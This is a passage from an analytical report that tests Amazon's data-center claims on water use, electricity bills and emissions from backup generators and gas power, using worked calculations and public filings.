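This is plausible, but only if "data center" means a single building. Cleanview's data file covers 825 Amazon buildings on 149 campuses in the United States, including planned ones, an average of between five and six per campus. If each building used 13,000 gallons a day, an average campus would use about 72,000. So an official who hears "13,000 gallons" at a public meeting should ask how many buildings Amazon plans. Indiana's total works out to about 66,000 gallons a day, five times the average for a data center.

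The comparison with 170,000 gallons a day is doubtful because it implies that Amazon's average data center uses one-thirteenth as much water as a typical one, while Amazon claims to be only seven times more efficient. The rest of the gap probably comes from comparing buildings of different sizes. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers used 17 billion gallons directly for cooling in 2023, according to Latitude Media. About 270 data centers using 170,000 gallons a day would account for that total, and the country has thousands. The 170,000 figure therefore seems to describe large facilities, while Amazon's average may include small ones and shared buildings where it rents part of the space.

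Garman has a stronger case when he rejects the claim that a typical data center uses five million gallons of water a day. One data center using that much would account for almost three quarters of Amazon's worldwide total.

### What a yearly average hides

Amazon expects its data centers in St. Joseph County, Indiana, to use no cooling water from October to March, and to use it for a few hours on an average day from April to September. A yearly average spreads that use over all twelve months.

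Suppose, for illustration, that AWS used all 24.2 million gallons it withdrew in Indiana in 2025 for cooling on this schedule, and that "a few hours" means four. In reality, offices and other sites use some water too.

| How the water is averaged | Amount |
|---|---|
| Over the whole year | 66,000 gallons a day |
| Over April to September | 132,000 gallons a day |
| Over the hours of water cooling | 33,000 gallons an hour |
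| On a hot day with 12 hours of water cooling | 397,000 gallons |

Four hours a day for six months is about 730 hours, or 8% of the year. That fits Amazon's statement that its usual cooling design needs water less than 10% of the time. Even so, on the hottest days the data centers would use six times as much water as on an average day.

A water utility has to build its pumps, pipes and treatment plant for peak demand, not average demand. In a town that can supply one million gallons a day, 66,000 gallons is about 7% of capacity and 397,000 is about 40%. On the hot day, residents are also likely to be watering their lawns, and the river is likely to be low. Amazon could keep its promise to publish yearly figures without disclosing this peak.

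Yearly totals also combine water use in wet and dry places. Amazon reports that 22% of withdrawals at its owned and leased data centers were in regions with high or extremely high water stress, where people already use a large share of the available water. It doesn't use water for cooling in some of its most water-stressed regions, including India and South Africa. A resident of a dry American county would still need to know how much of the 22% came from that county.

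### Golf courses and "0.5%" of industrial water

Garman wrote that US golf courses use about 200 times as much water as all of Amazon's data centers. The Executive Brief's *Amazon says AI data centers used 2.5B gallons in 2025* gives a golf figure of 531 billion gallons a year, 212 times Amazon's 2.5 billion. At that rate, golf courses use Amazon's yearly total in less than two days, as Garman claims. The comparison is slightly unfair to Amazon because it counts only US golf courses but includes Amazon's data centers worldwide.

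But the United States has roughly 16,000 golf courses, so an average one uses about 91,000 gallons a day, close to the 72,000 gallons an average Amazon campus uses. An average campus would therefore add roughly as much to a county's water use as one more golf course, and a campus with 20 buildings would add roughly as much as three. A data center may need drinking water, though, while many golf courses irrigate from ponds or with reclaimed water.

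Garman also says that data centers' direct water consumption is about 0.5% of direct industrial water use in the United States, which is plausible. The US Geological Survey estimated that industry withdrew about 14.8 billion gallons a day from its own sources in 2015, or 5.4 trillion a year. Half a percent of that is 27 billion gallons, which falls between Berkeley Lab's estimate of 17 billion for data centers in 2023 and its projection of nearly 33 billion for 2028.

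The 0.5% figure seems to compare the water data centers consume with the water industry withdraws. Factories return much of the water they withdraw, while evaporative cooling loses most of its water to the air. If factories consumed 15% of what they withdrew (an illustrative share), data centers would consume about 3% as much water as industry, not 0.5%.

In the same sentence, Garman calls data centers' water use "orders of magnitude less" than that of golf courses. That is true of Amazon's data centers, but not of all US data centers combined, which use 17 billion gallons. Golf courses use about 31 times as much, and that ratio could fall to 16 by 2028.

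Both comparisons also leave out the water that power plants use to make the data centers' electricity. A gas or nuclear plant boils water to drive a turbine and then cools the steam, often by evaporating more water. The table shows how much water each kind of source would use, at typical rates, if it supplied all of the estimated 89 TWh.

| Source of the electricity | Water consumed per kilowatt-hour | Total for Amazon's data centers | Golf compared with direct and indirect use together |
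|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | Almost none | Almost none | About 210 times |
| Efficient gas plants with cooling towers | 0.75 liters | 18 billion gallons | 26 times |
| Nuclear plants with cooling towers | 2.5 liters | 59 billion gallons | 9 times |
| US mix for data centers in 2023, as Berkeley Lab estimated it | 4.5 liters | 106 billion gallons | 5 times |

The last row is high partly because Berkeley Lab counts evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, which would mostly happen anyway. Amazon could argue for the first row because it matches all its electricity with renewable energy, but the plants that supply a data center may still burn gas. Even with efficient gas plants, the indirect water would be about seven times what Amazon's data centers withdraw directly. Meta is the only company that reports indirect water consumption, according to a study from Vrije Universiteit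 Amsterdam that Latitude Media cites.

Making the chips takes much less water. A factory uses roughly 2,200 gallons for each silicon wafer. If an AI chip and its memory take up a tenth of a wafer, a million of them would need about 220 million gallons, or 9% of what Amazon's data centers withdraw in a year. Most of these factories are in Asia, so their water use hardly affects the American counties that host data centers.

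Indirect water use, the water used to generate a data center's electricity, matters for judging a national claim. It may not matter to the town with the data center, since the power plant could be on another river. The county should ask where the electricity will come from and whether a power plant that shares the town's water supply will run more.

### What the law requires, and what researchers want

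Federal law does not generally require data centers to publish their energy or water use. Securities law rarely requires it either, because one site's water use seldom matters to investors. The federal Energy Information Administration can require companies to answer its surveys, but it usually publishes totals that don't identify individual companies.

State water law is more useful. In Indiana, anyone with the capacity to withdraw more than 100,000 gallons a day from a river or well has to register and report yearly. In Virginia, reporting generally begins when withdrawals average more than 10,000 gallons a day in any month. But these rules apply to whoever takes the water from the source, so if Amazon buys water from a utility, the utility reports only its own total, which doesn't show Amazon's share.

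California's legislature passed a bill that would have made data centers report their water use, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025. The European Union already requires larger data centers to report their energy and water use each year, but it keeps the figures for individual sites confidential, so they don't help neighbors much. Amazon has to collect site figures in Europe, so it would have trouble arguing that it can't do the same in Ohio.

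The Vrije Universiteit study, which appeared in January 2026, argues that operators "urgently" need to disclose more granular information about energy and water. For a host community, that would mean at least:

- monthly withdrawals for each site, with the highest day
- separate figures for drinking water, reclaimed water and groundwater
- the amount the site returns through the sewer
- yearly electricity use for each site, including leased ones

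A company could reasonably object that detailed electricity figures might show competitors how busy a site is. Publishing the figures a year late could address most of that concern. It is less clear what competitors would gain from a monthly water total.

### What a local water utility can supply now

A host community can get most of the water figures from the local utility without waiting for Amazon's next report. The utility reads the data center's water meter, usually every month, to bill it, and may have a separate meter for reclaimed water. If the meter sends hourly readings, as many newer ones do, the utility can also find the highest daily and hourly use. The service agreement should give the maximum flow the utility has agreed to provide, which is often the best guide to how much the data center could use in a heat wave.

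The sewer bill can be used to estimate how much water a data center consumes. If the utility delivers 6 million gallons in July and receives 1 million back, the data center probably evaporated about 5 million. Some utilities estimate sewer flow from the water meter instead of measuring it, so asking which method they use is useful.

Some states protect customers' usage data from records requests, and a company may claim that its usage is a trade secret. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, fought for about a year to keep Google's water use private before releasing the figures in 2022. The figures showed that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water, even though Google's share of national water use was tiny at the time.

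A reporter can also use the utility's readings to check Amazon's figures. In Indiana, the reporter could ask every utility that serves an AWS site how much water it delivered there in 2025, add any withdrawals from AWS's own wells listed in state records, and compare the sum with Amazon's figure of 91,720,448 liters. If the sum were much larger, Amazon would have to explain the difference. A smaller sum might only mean that the reporter had missed a site.

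## The promise not to raise electricity bills

Amazon has made two similar promises about electricity. In the Data Center Commitment of October 2026, it describes the prices it pays as "sufficient to cover both the energy and infrastructure improvements that may be required". Its policy executive Shannon Kellogg had made a stronger promise in July, saying Amazon was committed to ensuring that its data centers "do not increase consumer electricity bills", according to the Lexington Institute's *Shannon Kellogg Full Transcript* (2026). Amazon could keep the October promise and still break Kellogg's, because a data center can pay every cost its utility assigns to it and still raise its neighbors' bills.

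### How a new customer's costs reach other people's bills

A state commission sets a private utility's prices in a rate case. It adds up the allowed costs, including a profit on what the utility has built, and divides the total among classes of customers such as households, shops and factories. Martin and Peskoe (2025) explain in *Extracting Profits from the Public* that this formula encouraged utilities to expand and spread the cost over everyone. They argue that it works badly when a few technology companies cause most of the expansion.

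| Cost | Who normally pays | How a data center can raise other bills |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | In a wholesale market, all buyers pay roughly what the most expensive plant needed at that moment charges | Expensive plants run more often |
| Capacity, which is what generators earn for being available | Utilities, according to their customers' share of peak demand | Demand outgrows supply, and the price rises for everyone |
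| New transmission lines | The data center usually pays for its own connection, and many utilities share the cost of large regional lines | Households help pay for lines that mainly serve data centers |
| Equipment for demand that never arrives | The customers who remain, unless a contract makes the data center pay | The utility builds for a data center that closes early or never opens |

The cost of a new transmission line can be spread across many states. PJM runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market in 13 states and the District of Columbia, from New Jersey to northern Illinois. It generally charges half the cost of each of its largest new lines to utilities across the whole region according to their peak demand, and the other half to the utilities whose customers use the line most. A household in New Jersey can therefore pay a little toward a line needed because of data centers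 in Virginia.

### An example in which bills fall, and one in which they rise

Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year and has annual fixed costs of $1 billion for its plants and wires, so its customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour toward those costs. A data center then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of sales, and everyone keeps paying the same average rate.

| | Before | Data center adds $100 million of fixed costs | Data center adds $300 million |
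|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs per year | $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Sales in kilowatt-hours | 10 billion | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour | 10.0 cents | 9.2 cents | 10.8 cents |
| Household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month | $90.00 | $82.50 | $97.50 |

Bills fall if the new fixed costs divided by the new sales come to less than the old average of 10 cents, which here means new fixed costs under $200 million. A utility with spare plants and wires can easily stay under that amount, while one that has to build a power plant and a long transmission line may exceed it.

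In the expensive case, the data center adds $300 million in costs but pays $217 million, so other customers pay the remaining $83 million. Amazon's October promise addresses this problem. A commission can fix it by charging the data center the full $300 million, which would return the household's bill to $90.

Capacity is different because PJM buys it in auctions, in which nearly all buyers in an area pay the same price. If a region needs 100,000 megawatts and data centers add another 5,000 when few new plants are available, the added demand can raise the price for all of those buyers.

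| | Without data centers | With data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per megawatt per day | $100 | $300 |
| Data centers pay per year | Nothing | $0.55 billion |
| Everyone else pays per year | $3.65 billion | $10.95 billion |

The data centers pay the full market price for every megawatt they need, yet everyone else pays $7.3 billion more. The extra money goes to the owners of power plants, most of which already existed. High prices should eventually attract new plants, which would bring prices back down, but plants take years to build. In PJM's July 2026 auction, the price hit its cap and the shortage still grew, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*.

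### Large-load tariffs and minimum payments

A large-load tariff is a set of utility terms for very large customers. Its main purpose is to make a data center pay for the equipment built for it, even if the center uses less power than planned.

Indiana Michigan Power's tariff is a good example, because Amazon is a customer and Inside the Suits has read the tariff sheets. It applies to customers of at least 70 megawatts at one site, or 150 across several. They must:

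- sign a contract for at least 12 years
- pay each month for at least 80% of the capacity in the contract, or 80% of their highest demand in the past 11 months if that is more
- pay an exit fee if they cut their capacity by more than 20%
- provide collateral if the utility asks for it.

Suppose a company signs up for 500 megawatts, uses only 100, and pays a demand charge of $20 per kilowatt a month. Without a minimum, it would pay $2 million a month. The 80% rule raises that to $8 million, compared with $10 million at full use. If the utility needs the whole $10 million to cover its costs, other customers or the utility's shareholders must cover the remaining $2 million a month.

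A 12-year contract may also be too short. Utilities commonly recover the cost of lines and substations over about 40 years. If a utility spends $600 million on them and recovers an equal amount each year, it still has $420 million to recover after year 12. That is fine if the data center stays or another customer replaces it. But if AI companies need much less power by then, households could have to pay the rest.

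Amazon says its guarantee to pay for at least 80% of its projected demand in Indiana helps protect customers. That description is accurate, as Inside the Suits points out, but the tariff requires the same of any data center that size. Amazon did help shape the terms, which came from a settlement among the utility, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and consumer advocates that regulators approved, according to Fortune (2025).

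Amazon also says it has taken part in rate proceedings in Indiana, Missouri, Ohio, Oregon and Virginia to protect ratepayers. In Ohio, however, Amazon and other technology companies opposed a plan by the utility AEP Ohio to make new data centers pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. The companies backed a rival settlement, but regulators approved AEP Ohio's terms in July 2025. More recently, Amazon and other developers have sided with consumers against some utilities that wanted the public to pay part of the cost, according to Vaughan, in *Why Amazon and Microsoft Are Taking Communities' Side Against Utilities*.

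### Did data centers cause a 76% price rise?

In May 2026, news reports blamed data centers for a 76% rise in power prices on the PJM grid. Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) attributed the rise to "rampant demand from data centers", and Marshall (2026) was headlined *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*. Both reported on figures from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that checks PJM's markets for the federal energy regulator.

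The 76% increase in wholesale power costs is real, but the monitor did not attribute all of it to data centers. Its announcement, *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026), reports that the total cost of wholesale power rose 75.5%, from $77.78 per megawatt-hour in the first three months of 2025 to $136.53 in the same months of 2026.

| Part of the wholesale cost | Rise per megawatt-hour | Share of the rise |
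|---|---|---|
| Energy | $42.90 | 73% |
| Capacity | $14.21 | 24% |
| Transmission | $0.94 | 2% |
| Everything else | $0.70 | 1% |

The monitor blames data centers mainly for higher capacity costs, which account for about a quarter of the rise. Most of the rest came from energy prices, which rose for several reasons, including fuel costs, overloaded power lines and a severe winter. Wholesale power cost $191 per megawatt-hour in January, when a storm hit the region, and $85 in March. Over the first half of the year, the rise was 50%.

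Monitoring Analytics calculated in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in that half-year and would have cost $103.40 if data centers had not raised capacity prices. The difference of about $11 would add roughly $10 a month to the bill of a household using 900 kilowatt-hours, if its utility passed on the average cost. The $11 difference equals at most 29% of the half-year's price rise.

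However, the $11 excludes data centers' effect on energy and transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026), which could be large. MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* reports that charges linked to transmission limits made up 45% of the half-year's rise in energy prices. Large data centers can contribute to overloaded lines, but so can cold weather and plant outages, and the monitor's breakdown doesn't separate these causes.

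The capacity figures alone are very large. The monitor reran each of PJM's last four main auctions without any data centers, existing or forecast, and compared the results with what customers will pay.

| Year starting in June | Added cost | Share of all capacity charges |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026 | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027 | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | $6.3 billion | 38% |

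The share fell even though the data center demand in PJM's forecasts rose from 7,927 megawatts for the first of these years to 21,470 for the last. A price cap took effect for the year starting in June 2026, so extra demand has probably added more to the shortage than to the price. Under the demand curve that PJM originally proposed, customers would have paid $26.3 billion for 2027 instead of $16.4 billion, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

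Amazon could fairly raise two objections to the monitor's figures, though neither brings the effect close to zero. The figures compare the real grid with one that has no data centers, not even those that had operated for years before the AI boom. They also cover every company's data centers, with no estimate of Amazon's share.

A piece in RTO Insider argues that most current requests from data centers for power may never lead to a connection, and that uncertain forecasts may have cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. PJM's customers pay for the capacity bought to meet forecast demand whether or not anyone builds the data centers.

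The monitor wants PJM to hold a separate auction in which data centers sign long contracts directly with new power plants. Other customers would then neither compete with data centers for existing plants nor pay if a data center went bankrupt. PJM filed its own plan for an extra auction in August, but that plan relies on states to protect their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In November, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its regular December auction until PJM removes data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). If Amazon supported that request, it would be acting on Kellogg's promise as well as the narrower one in the Commitment.

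### Garman's argument from states

Garman calls the claim that data centers are driving up all energy rates "misleading and convenient scapegoating." He writes that costs have risen in some states with many data centers, such as Illinois and New York, and fallen in others, such as Indiana and Mississippi. In places like Texas, he writes, they have grown more slowly than the national average. Where rates are rising, he mainly blames an old grid that nobody expanded in time.

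Garman is right that data centers aren't raising rates everywhere, but the comparison can't show what would have happened in each state without data centers. The comparison is also hard to check because Garman doesn't give a time period or specify whether "costs" means the price per kilowatt-hour or the monthly bill.

Amazon has published two versions of the benefit to electricity customers in Mississippi. According to Amazon, the head of the utility Entergy Mississippi says its plans will "reduce bill increases by 16%" over the next few years. On its FAQ page, Amazon says bills will be 16% lower than they would have been without the data center. If a $150 bill was going to rise by $20, it would rise to $166.80 under the first version and fall to $142.80 under the second.

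Outsiders can't easily find out which is right. Mississippi's legislature reduced the state regulator's role in overseeing what Entergy spends to serve Amazon, and the rates Amazon pays are confidential, according to News From The States.

**Indiana.** Whether costs "went down" in Indiana depends on the utility and the year. Indiana Michigan Power has filed to reduce its rates and cited data centers as the reason, which is good evidence for Amazon's case. But it is one of five large private electric utilities in the state, and average household bills across the five rose about 17% in the year to July 2025, according to the Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group.

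Northern Illinois belongs to PJM, and the jump in capacity prices raised bills there in June 2025. Illinois is therefore a poor example of rates rising mainly for reasons other than data centers. A data center in Virginia can raise the capacity price in Illinois or New Jersey, which is a general weakness of comparing states. Virginia's customers are partly protected because their largest utility owns many power plants, which earn more when the capacity price rises.

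The New York example supports Garman better. Electricity use there fell while prices rose sharply, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a study by the consultancy E3 for the data center industry. When less electricity is sold, each kilowatt-hour has to cover more of the grid's fixed costs.

Most of Texas has no capacity market, so the PJM problem can't arise there in the same form. The state also has plenty of wind, sunshine and gas. But large users have been able to reduce their share of transmission charges by using less power during four summer peaks. This leaves more of the cost for other customers, which wouldn't be visible in a low average price for the state.

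Statewide average prices can also be misleading if they combine all types of customer. Suppose households use 10 billion kilowatt-hours at 15 cents each, and data centers then start using another 10 billion at 7 cents. The average price drops to 11 cents, although households still pay 15.

Garman is partly right to blame the old grid. Utilities are spending heavily to replace equipment, and energy becomes more expensive when there are too few lines to carry power around a bottleneck. But in the first half of 2026, PJM's transmission charges rose only 6% while its capacity charges tripled, so replacing old lines can't explain most of the recent rise in PJM's wholesale costs.

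### What researchers have found

The best evidence for Amazon's side is *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025), a peer-reviewed Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study by Ryan Wiser and colleagues. It compared states from 2019 to 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew faster. A 10% increase in use was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, which is what we would expect from the first example above for grids with spare capacity.

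But the study ends in 2024, and PJM's customers only began paying the much higher capacity prices in June 2025. Cheap power also attracts data centers, which may explain part of the pattern.

Asa Watten, John Bistline and Geoffrey Blanford tried to solve that second problem in a 2026 study. They used the US government's 1947 plan for interstate highways, since fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways and data centers tend to follow the cables. The planners couldn't have chosen routes based on today's electricity prices. The opinion newsletter amuse on X cites the study as evidence that data centers don't push up bills. A weakness of the method is that highways also brought people and factories, which may affect electricity prices in other ways.

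In Virginia, the state with the largest cluster of data centers, the legislative auditor found that "current rates appropriately allocate costs to the classes and customers responsible", according to AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*. The auditor also projected that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household bill by 2040, after inflation, a figure that also appears in *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026). Both findings can be true, because household bills can rise with the total cost of the system even if each customer pays a fair share. AEI objects that the highest estimates assume companies can build data centers as fast as they like, which seems unlikely.

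Amazon relies most on a study of four of its data centers that it commissioned from E3. PG&E's *How Data Centers Like Amazon's Can Lower Electricity Bills* (2026) reports that Amazon paid more than it cost to serve in every place E3 studied. Amazon's funding is a reason to check the study's assumptions, though it doesn't make the result wrong. More importantly, a data center can pass this kind of test and still raise the regional capacity price. E3's report for the industry lists data center growth among the factors pushing up capacity prices in PJM.

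*AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, by the environmental group NRDC, concludes that data centers have raised costs in some parts of the grid and that each utility needs to be analyzed separately.

### The $1 billion of savings in northern Indiana

Amazon's strongest example is its agreement with the Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO). Amazon says that regulators approved the agreement and that it will save NIPSCO's other customers about $1 billion over 15 years.

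NIPSCO's parent company set up a separate generation company, GenCo, to supply data centers. GenCo plans to have 3 gigawatts of capacity, with 2.4 for Amazon's data centers and 0.6 to support reliability for all NIPSCO customers, according to POWER Magazine. Amazon's payments are supposed to cover the cost of the new plants and lines, which would keep it out of ordinary customers' rates. This arrangement is close to what the PJM monitor recommends, although NIPSCO belongs to a different regional grid.

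The $1 billion is spread over 15 years, or about $67 million a year. NIPSCO has roughly half a million electric customers, so an equal split would give each about $11 a month. But the savings probably won't be equal, because NIPSCO also serves steel mills and other factories that use large amounts of power. If households received a third of the money, they would save an average of less than $4 a month. The delay also reduces the value of the money. At a discount rate of 7%, the $1 billion is worth about $600 million today.

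The 600 megawatts may also be less generous than they sound. Every grid needs more capacity than its expected peak demand in case plants fail, so Amazon's own data centers would need some of the extra capacity.

Customers can save $1 billion compared with what they would otherwise have paid and still see their bills go up. To judge the claim, a resident of northern Indiana would need to know whether the savings are a fixed credit or depend on how much power Amazon uses, and who pays if the new plants cost more than planned. The resident could look for these details in the regulator's order and NIPSCO's later rate filings.

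### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon made the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House in March, alongside Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The pledge lets the companies "build, bring, or buy" the power for their data centers. According to The Key Executives, they also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for capacity they reserve but don't use. This last promise goes further than Indiana's 80% minimum.

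The pledge is voluntary, as TechRadar's *The American people should not be footing the bill* notes. In July the White House expanded it to utilities, developers and state governors, and it now covers more than 300 organizations, according to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. In the signed version for governors (White House, 2026), they promise to act only to the "greatest extent possible" in their positions.

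The word "buy" matters most for other customers' bills. Paying for a new power plant adds capacity to the region, but if Amazon buys power from an existing plant, other customers have to replace that power. Amazon's campus in Salem Township, Pennsylvania, is next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant, which has operated since the 1980s. Amazon argues that its money helps keep the plant open, but that would add to supply only if the plant would otherwise have closed. The PJM monitor interprets the pledge more strictly, as a promise that data centers will bring new generation or let the grid operator cut them off when power is short.

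New plants can also raise costs indirectly. According to Media Matters, Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said that companies can't build plants fast enough to meet data centers' demand, which makes gas turbines more expensive. Other turbine buyers then pay more too.

The Ratepayer Protection Act passed the House 417 to 3 but stalled in the Senate. It dealt with grid upgrades, so it might not have changed the effect on capacity prices.

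### Which filings would show whether Amazon keeps the promise

State commissions post most of these documents in online dockets, which anyone can search by the utility's name.

| Filing | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Large-load tariff or special contract | Minimum payment, contract length, exit fee and collateral |
| Cost-of-service study in a rate case | Whether data centers pay at least what they cost to serve |
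| Utility's long-term resource plan | Which plants and lines it would build without the data centers |
| Fuel and purchased-power filings | Whether households' energy charges rose after the data center opened |
| Transmission plans and federal rate filings | Which customers pay for new regional lines |
| Capacity auction results and the PJM monitor's analysis | How much data centers added to everyone's capacity charges |

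The cost-of-service study is the most direct test of the October promise. Suppose it costs a utility $100 million a year to serve its data centers. If they pay only $95 million, other customers or shareholders cover the remaining $5 million. If the study puts data centers in the same class as factories, the commission or a consumer advocate would have to ask the utility for separate figures.

The result also depends on how the utility divides shared costs, and experts can reasonably disagree about which method to use. Data centers run day and night, so a method based on the few hours of highest demand usually assigns them a smaller share than a method based on total energy use. Many states have a consumer advocate's office that represents households in rate cases, and a reporter should compare the utility's study with the one that office submits.

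Garofalo quotes Martin and Peskoe's warning that when a special contract sets a price below the cost of service, the utility will try to recover the shortfall from other customers in a later rate case. These contracts are often confidential, but consumer advocates can usually read them if they agree to keep them secret, so a resident can at least ask the advocate whether the payments cover the cost of service.

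None of this tests Kellogg's broader promise, because that would require an estimate of what bills would have been without the data centers. A commission can get one by ordering the utility to run its forecast twice, with and without them, and publish the difference in a typical household's bill. The county can ask for this before it votes on the site, which is better than waiting because once the utility has built the lines and plants, somebody has to pay for them whatever the forecast shows.

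## Backup generators, gas power and carbon emissions

A data center with its own power plant puts less strain on the grid, so it is less likely to raise its neighbors' bills, but the exhaust comes from the site itself. The Data Center Commitment covers exhaust only from diesel backup generators. Amazon promises that those at new sites will meet Tier 4, the strictest US federal emission standard for diesel generators, or an equivalent. The Commitment doesn't mention gas plants, although Amazon plans to power a campus in West Texas with one of the largest in the country.

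### What Tier 4 equipment removes

When the grid fails, batteries keep the servers running for the short time the backup generators need to start. Diesel suits these generators because the fuel can sit in a tank on site for months and the engines reach full power within seconds. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and fine particles, which harm the heart and lungs.

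Federal rules generally let large emergency generators meet the older Tier 2 standard, because they run so rarely. These are the limits for generators above 900 kilowatts, in grams per kilowatt-hour:

| Pollutant | Tier 2 | Tier 4 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 6.4, including hydrocarbons | 0.67 | About 90% |
| Particles | 0.20 | 0.03 | 85% |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.5 | 3.5 | None |
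| Carbon dioxide | No limit | No limit | None |

Most of the cut in nitrogen oxides comes from a catalyst that treats the exhaust with a urea solution. The catalyst works only when hot, and heating it can take 15 minutes or more after a cold start. Tier 4 therefore helps less during short monthly tests, which make up much of a typical generator's running time, than during long outages.

"Or equivalent" presumably allows Amazon to buy a Tier 2 engine and add a catalyst and a particle filter. That can work just as well, but a county should ask for test results, because the manufacturer's certificate covers only the engine.

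The promise doesn't cover existing generators, and those in Northern Virginia are mostly Tier 2. It is also unclear whether a new building on an old campus counts as a new site. The air permit application would show what Amazon is installing, since it normally lists each engine's model and emission rating. An application filed after 2 October 2026 for plain Tier 2 engines at a new site would show that Amazon had broken its promise.

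Amazon also wrote that in 2023 it started switching backup generators at some sites in the United States and Europe to renewable diesel, made from waste cooking oil and similar materials. Three years later, Amazon's *How we’re using less, doing more and investing where it counts* still describes the company as "starting to transition". The fuel can cut greenhouse gas emissions by up to 90% over its life cycle, but the engines still produce nitrogen oxides, so switching fuels doesn't replace Tier 4 equipment.

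### Why permits show far more pollution than generators emit

An air permit is based on a site's potential to emit, meaning the most it could release under the permit's limits. Because regulators can't know how long the next outage will last, the US Environmental Protection Agency suggests assuming an emergency generator runs 500 hours a year unless the permit sets a lower limit. In areas with clean air, a site that could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year generally faces a stricter federal review, so companies often accept a cap on hours or fuel to stay below that threshold.

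ServerNews' *Дурной пример заразителен* (2026), a Russian-language report, describes a complaint by the Southern Environmental Law Center about 649 diesel generators at Amazon's campus in Hamlet, Richmond County, North Carolina. The center accuses Amazon and the utility Duke Energy of trying to get around the Clean Air Act. The Tier 4 promise may not apply to these generators because construction had begun before October 2026.

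The table shows what 649 generators could emit if each produced 2.5 megawatts at full power and emitted as much as its limit allows. The 2.5-megawatt size is illustrative, and the Tier 4 column assumes the catalysts are already hot.

| Hours per generator per year | Nitrogen oxides, Tier 2 | Nitrogen oxides, Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 114 tons | 12 tons |
| 500 | 5,720 tons | 600 tons |

With Tier 2 engines of this size, the owner could stay under 250 tons only by running each one for no more than about 22 hours a year. A neighbor's figure of 5,720 tons and a company's figure of 114 tons could both be accurate for the same site.

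### Do generators really run ten hours a year?

Garman includes pollution among the "myths" and replies that backup generators sit idle 99.9% of the time and run for about ten hours a year. The two figures agree after rounding, since 0.1% of the 8,760 hours in a year is 8.8 hours.

State data make the claim plausible but don't confirm it. Virginia's legislative auditor found that data center generators in Northern Virginia emitted about 7% of what their permits allowed in 2023. That would equal ten hours of running time if the permits allowed an average of 143 hours, or 35 hours if they allowed 500. The figure also covers every company's data centers, not just Amazon's.

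Ten hours is an average, though. A three-day outage would add 72 hours, and all the generators would run at once. Grid operators may also want to use them more often. During a winter storm in January 2026, the US Energy Department authorized grid operators to call on backup generators at data centers.

The average for one generator is also a poor measure of how often a neighbor hears or smells one. At Hamlet, 649 generators running ten hours each would run 6,490 hours a year in total. If Amazon spread that testing evenly over the year's roughly 2,000 working hours, an average of about three generators would be running throughout each working day. Permits usually require a log of each generator's hours, so a resident can ask the state air regulator for the logs and check both the average and the test schedule.

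### The gas plant in Pecos County, Texas

The plant would stand about 17 miles north of Fort Stockton in Pecos County (the town of Pecos is in the next county). *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, from the Texas environmental regulator (TCEQ), lists the applicant as Pacifico GW LLC and the project as the GW Ranch Energy Center. TechRadar's *Amazon's new Texas AI data center could become the biggest CO2 polluter* reports that it would have 35 gas turbines with a total capacity of up to 7.65 gigawatts.

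Amazon's part in the project became public in August 2026. San Antonio Current's *Amazon's new Texas data center campus could become nation's largest polluter*, citing the newsletter Distilled, reports that Amazon has bought the land and acquired the permits. Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*, reports that Amazon confirmed it would pay the full cost of powering its operations at the site. Texas requires a new owner to notify the regulator, so the state's permit file should show whether Pacifico or Amazon now holds the permit.

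These are the main yearly amounts in the application, in US tons of 2,000 pounds:

| Pollutant | Proposed emissions |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases, as carbon dioxide equivalent | 33,212,285 |
| Carbon monoxide | 5,955 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2,830 |
| Ammonia | 1,925 |
| Fine particles | 991 |

Even with catalysts, the turbines' nitrogen oxide emissions would be about 25 times what the 649 generators in the earlier example would emit in ten hours with Tier 2 engines. Few people live near the site, which reduces the harm to health but not to the climate.

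The permit allows 30.1 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year, or 37% of everything Amazon emitted worldwide in 2025. This is a ceiling, and Techstrong IT notes that actual emissions could be substantially lower. But diesel generators emit so little of their permitted amount because they rarely run, while a plant that is a data center's only source of power has to run day and night. At full output all year, 7.65 gigawatts would produce 67 terawatt-hours, so the permit allows about 450 kilograms per megawatt-hour, a normal rate for gas turbines. Actual emissions will therefore depend mostly on how much of the plant Amazon builds and how heavily the company uses it.

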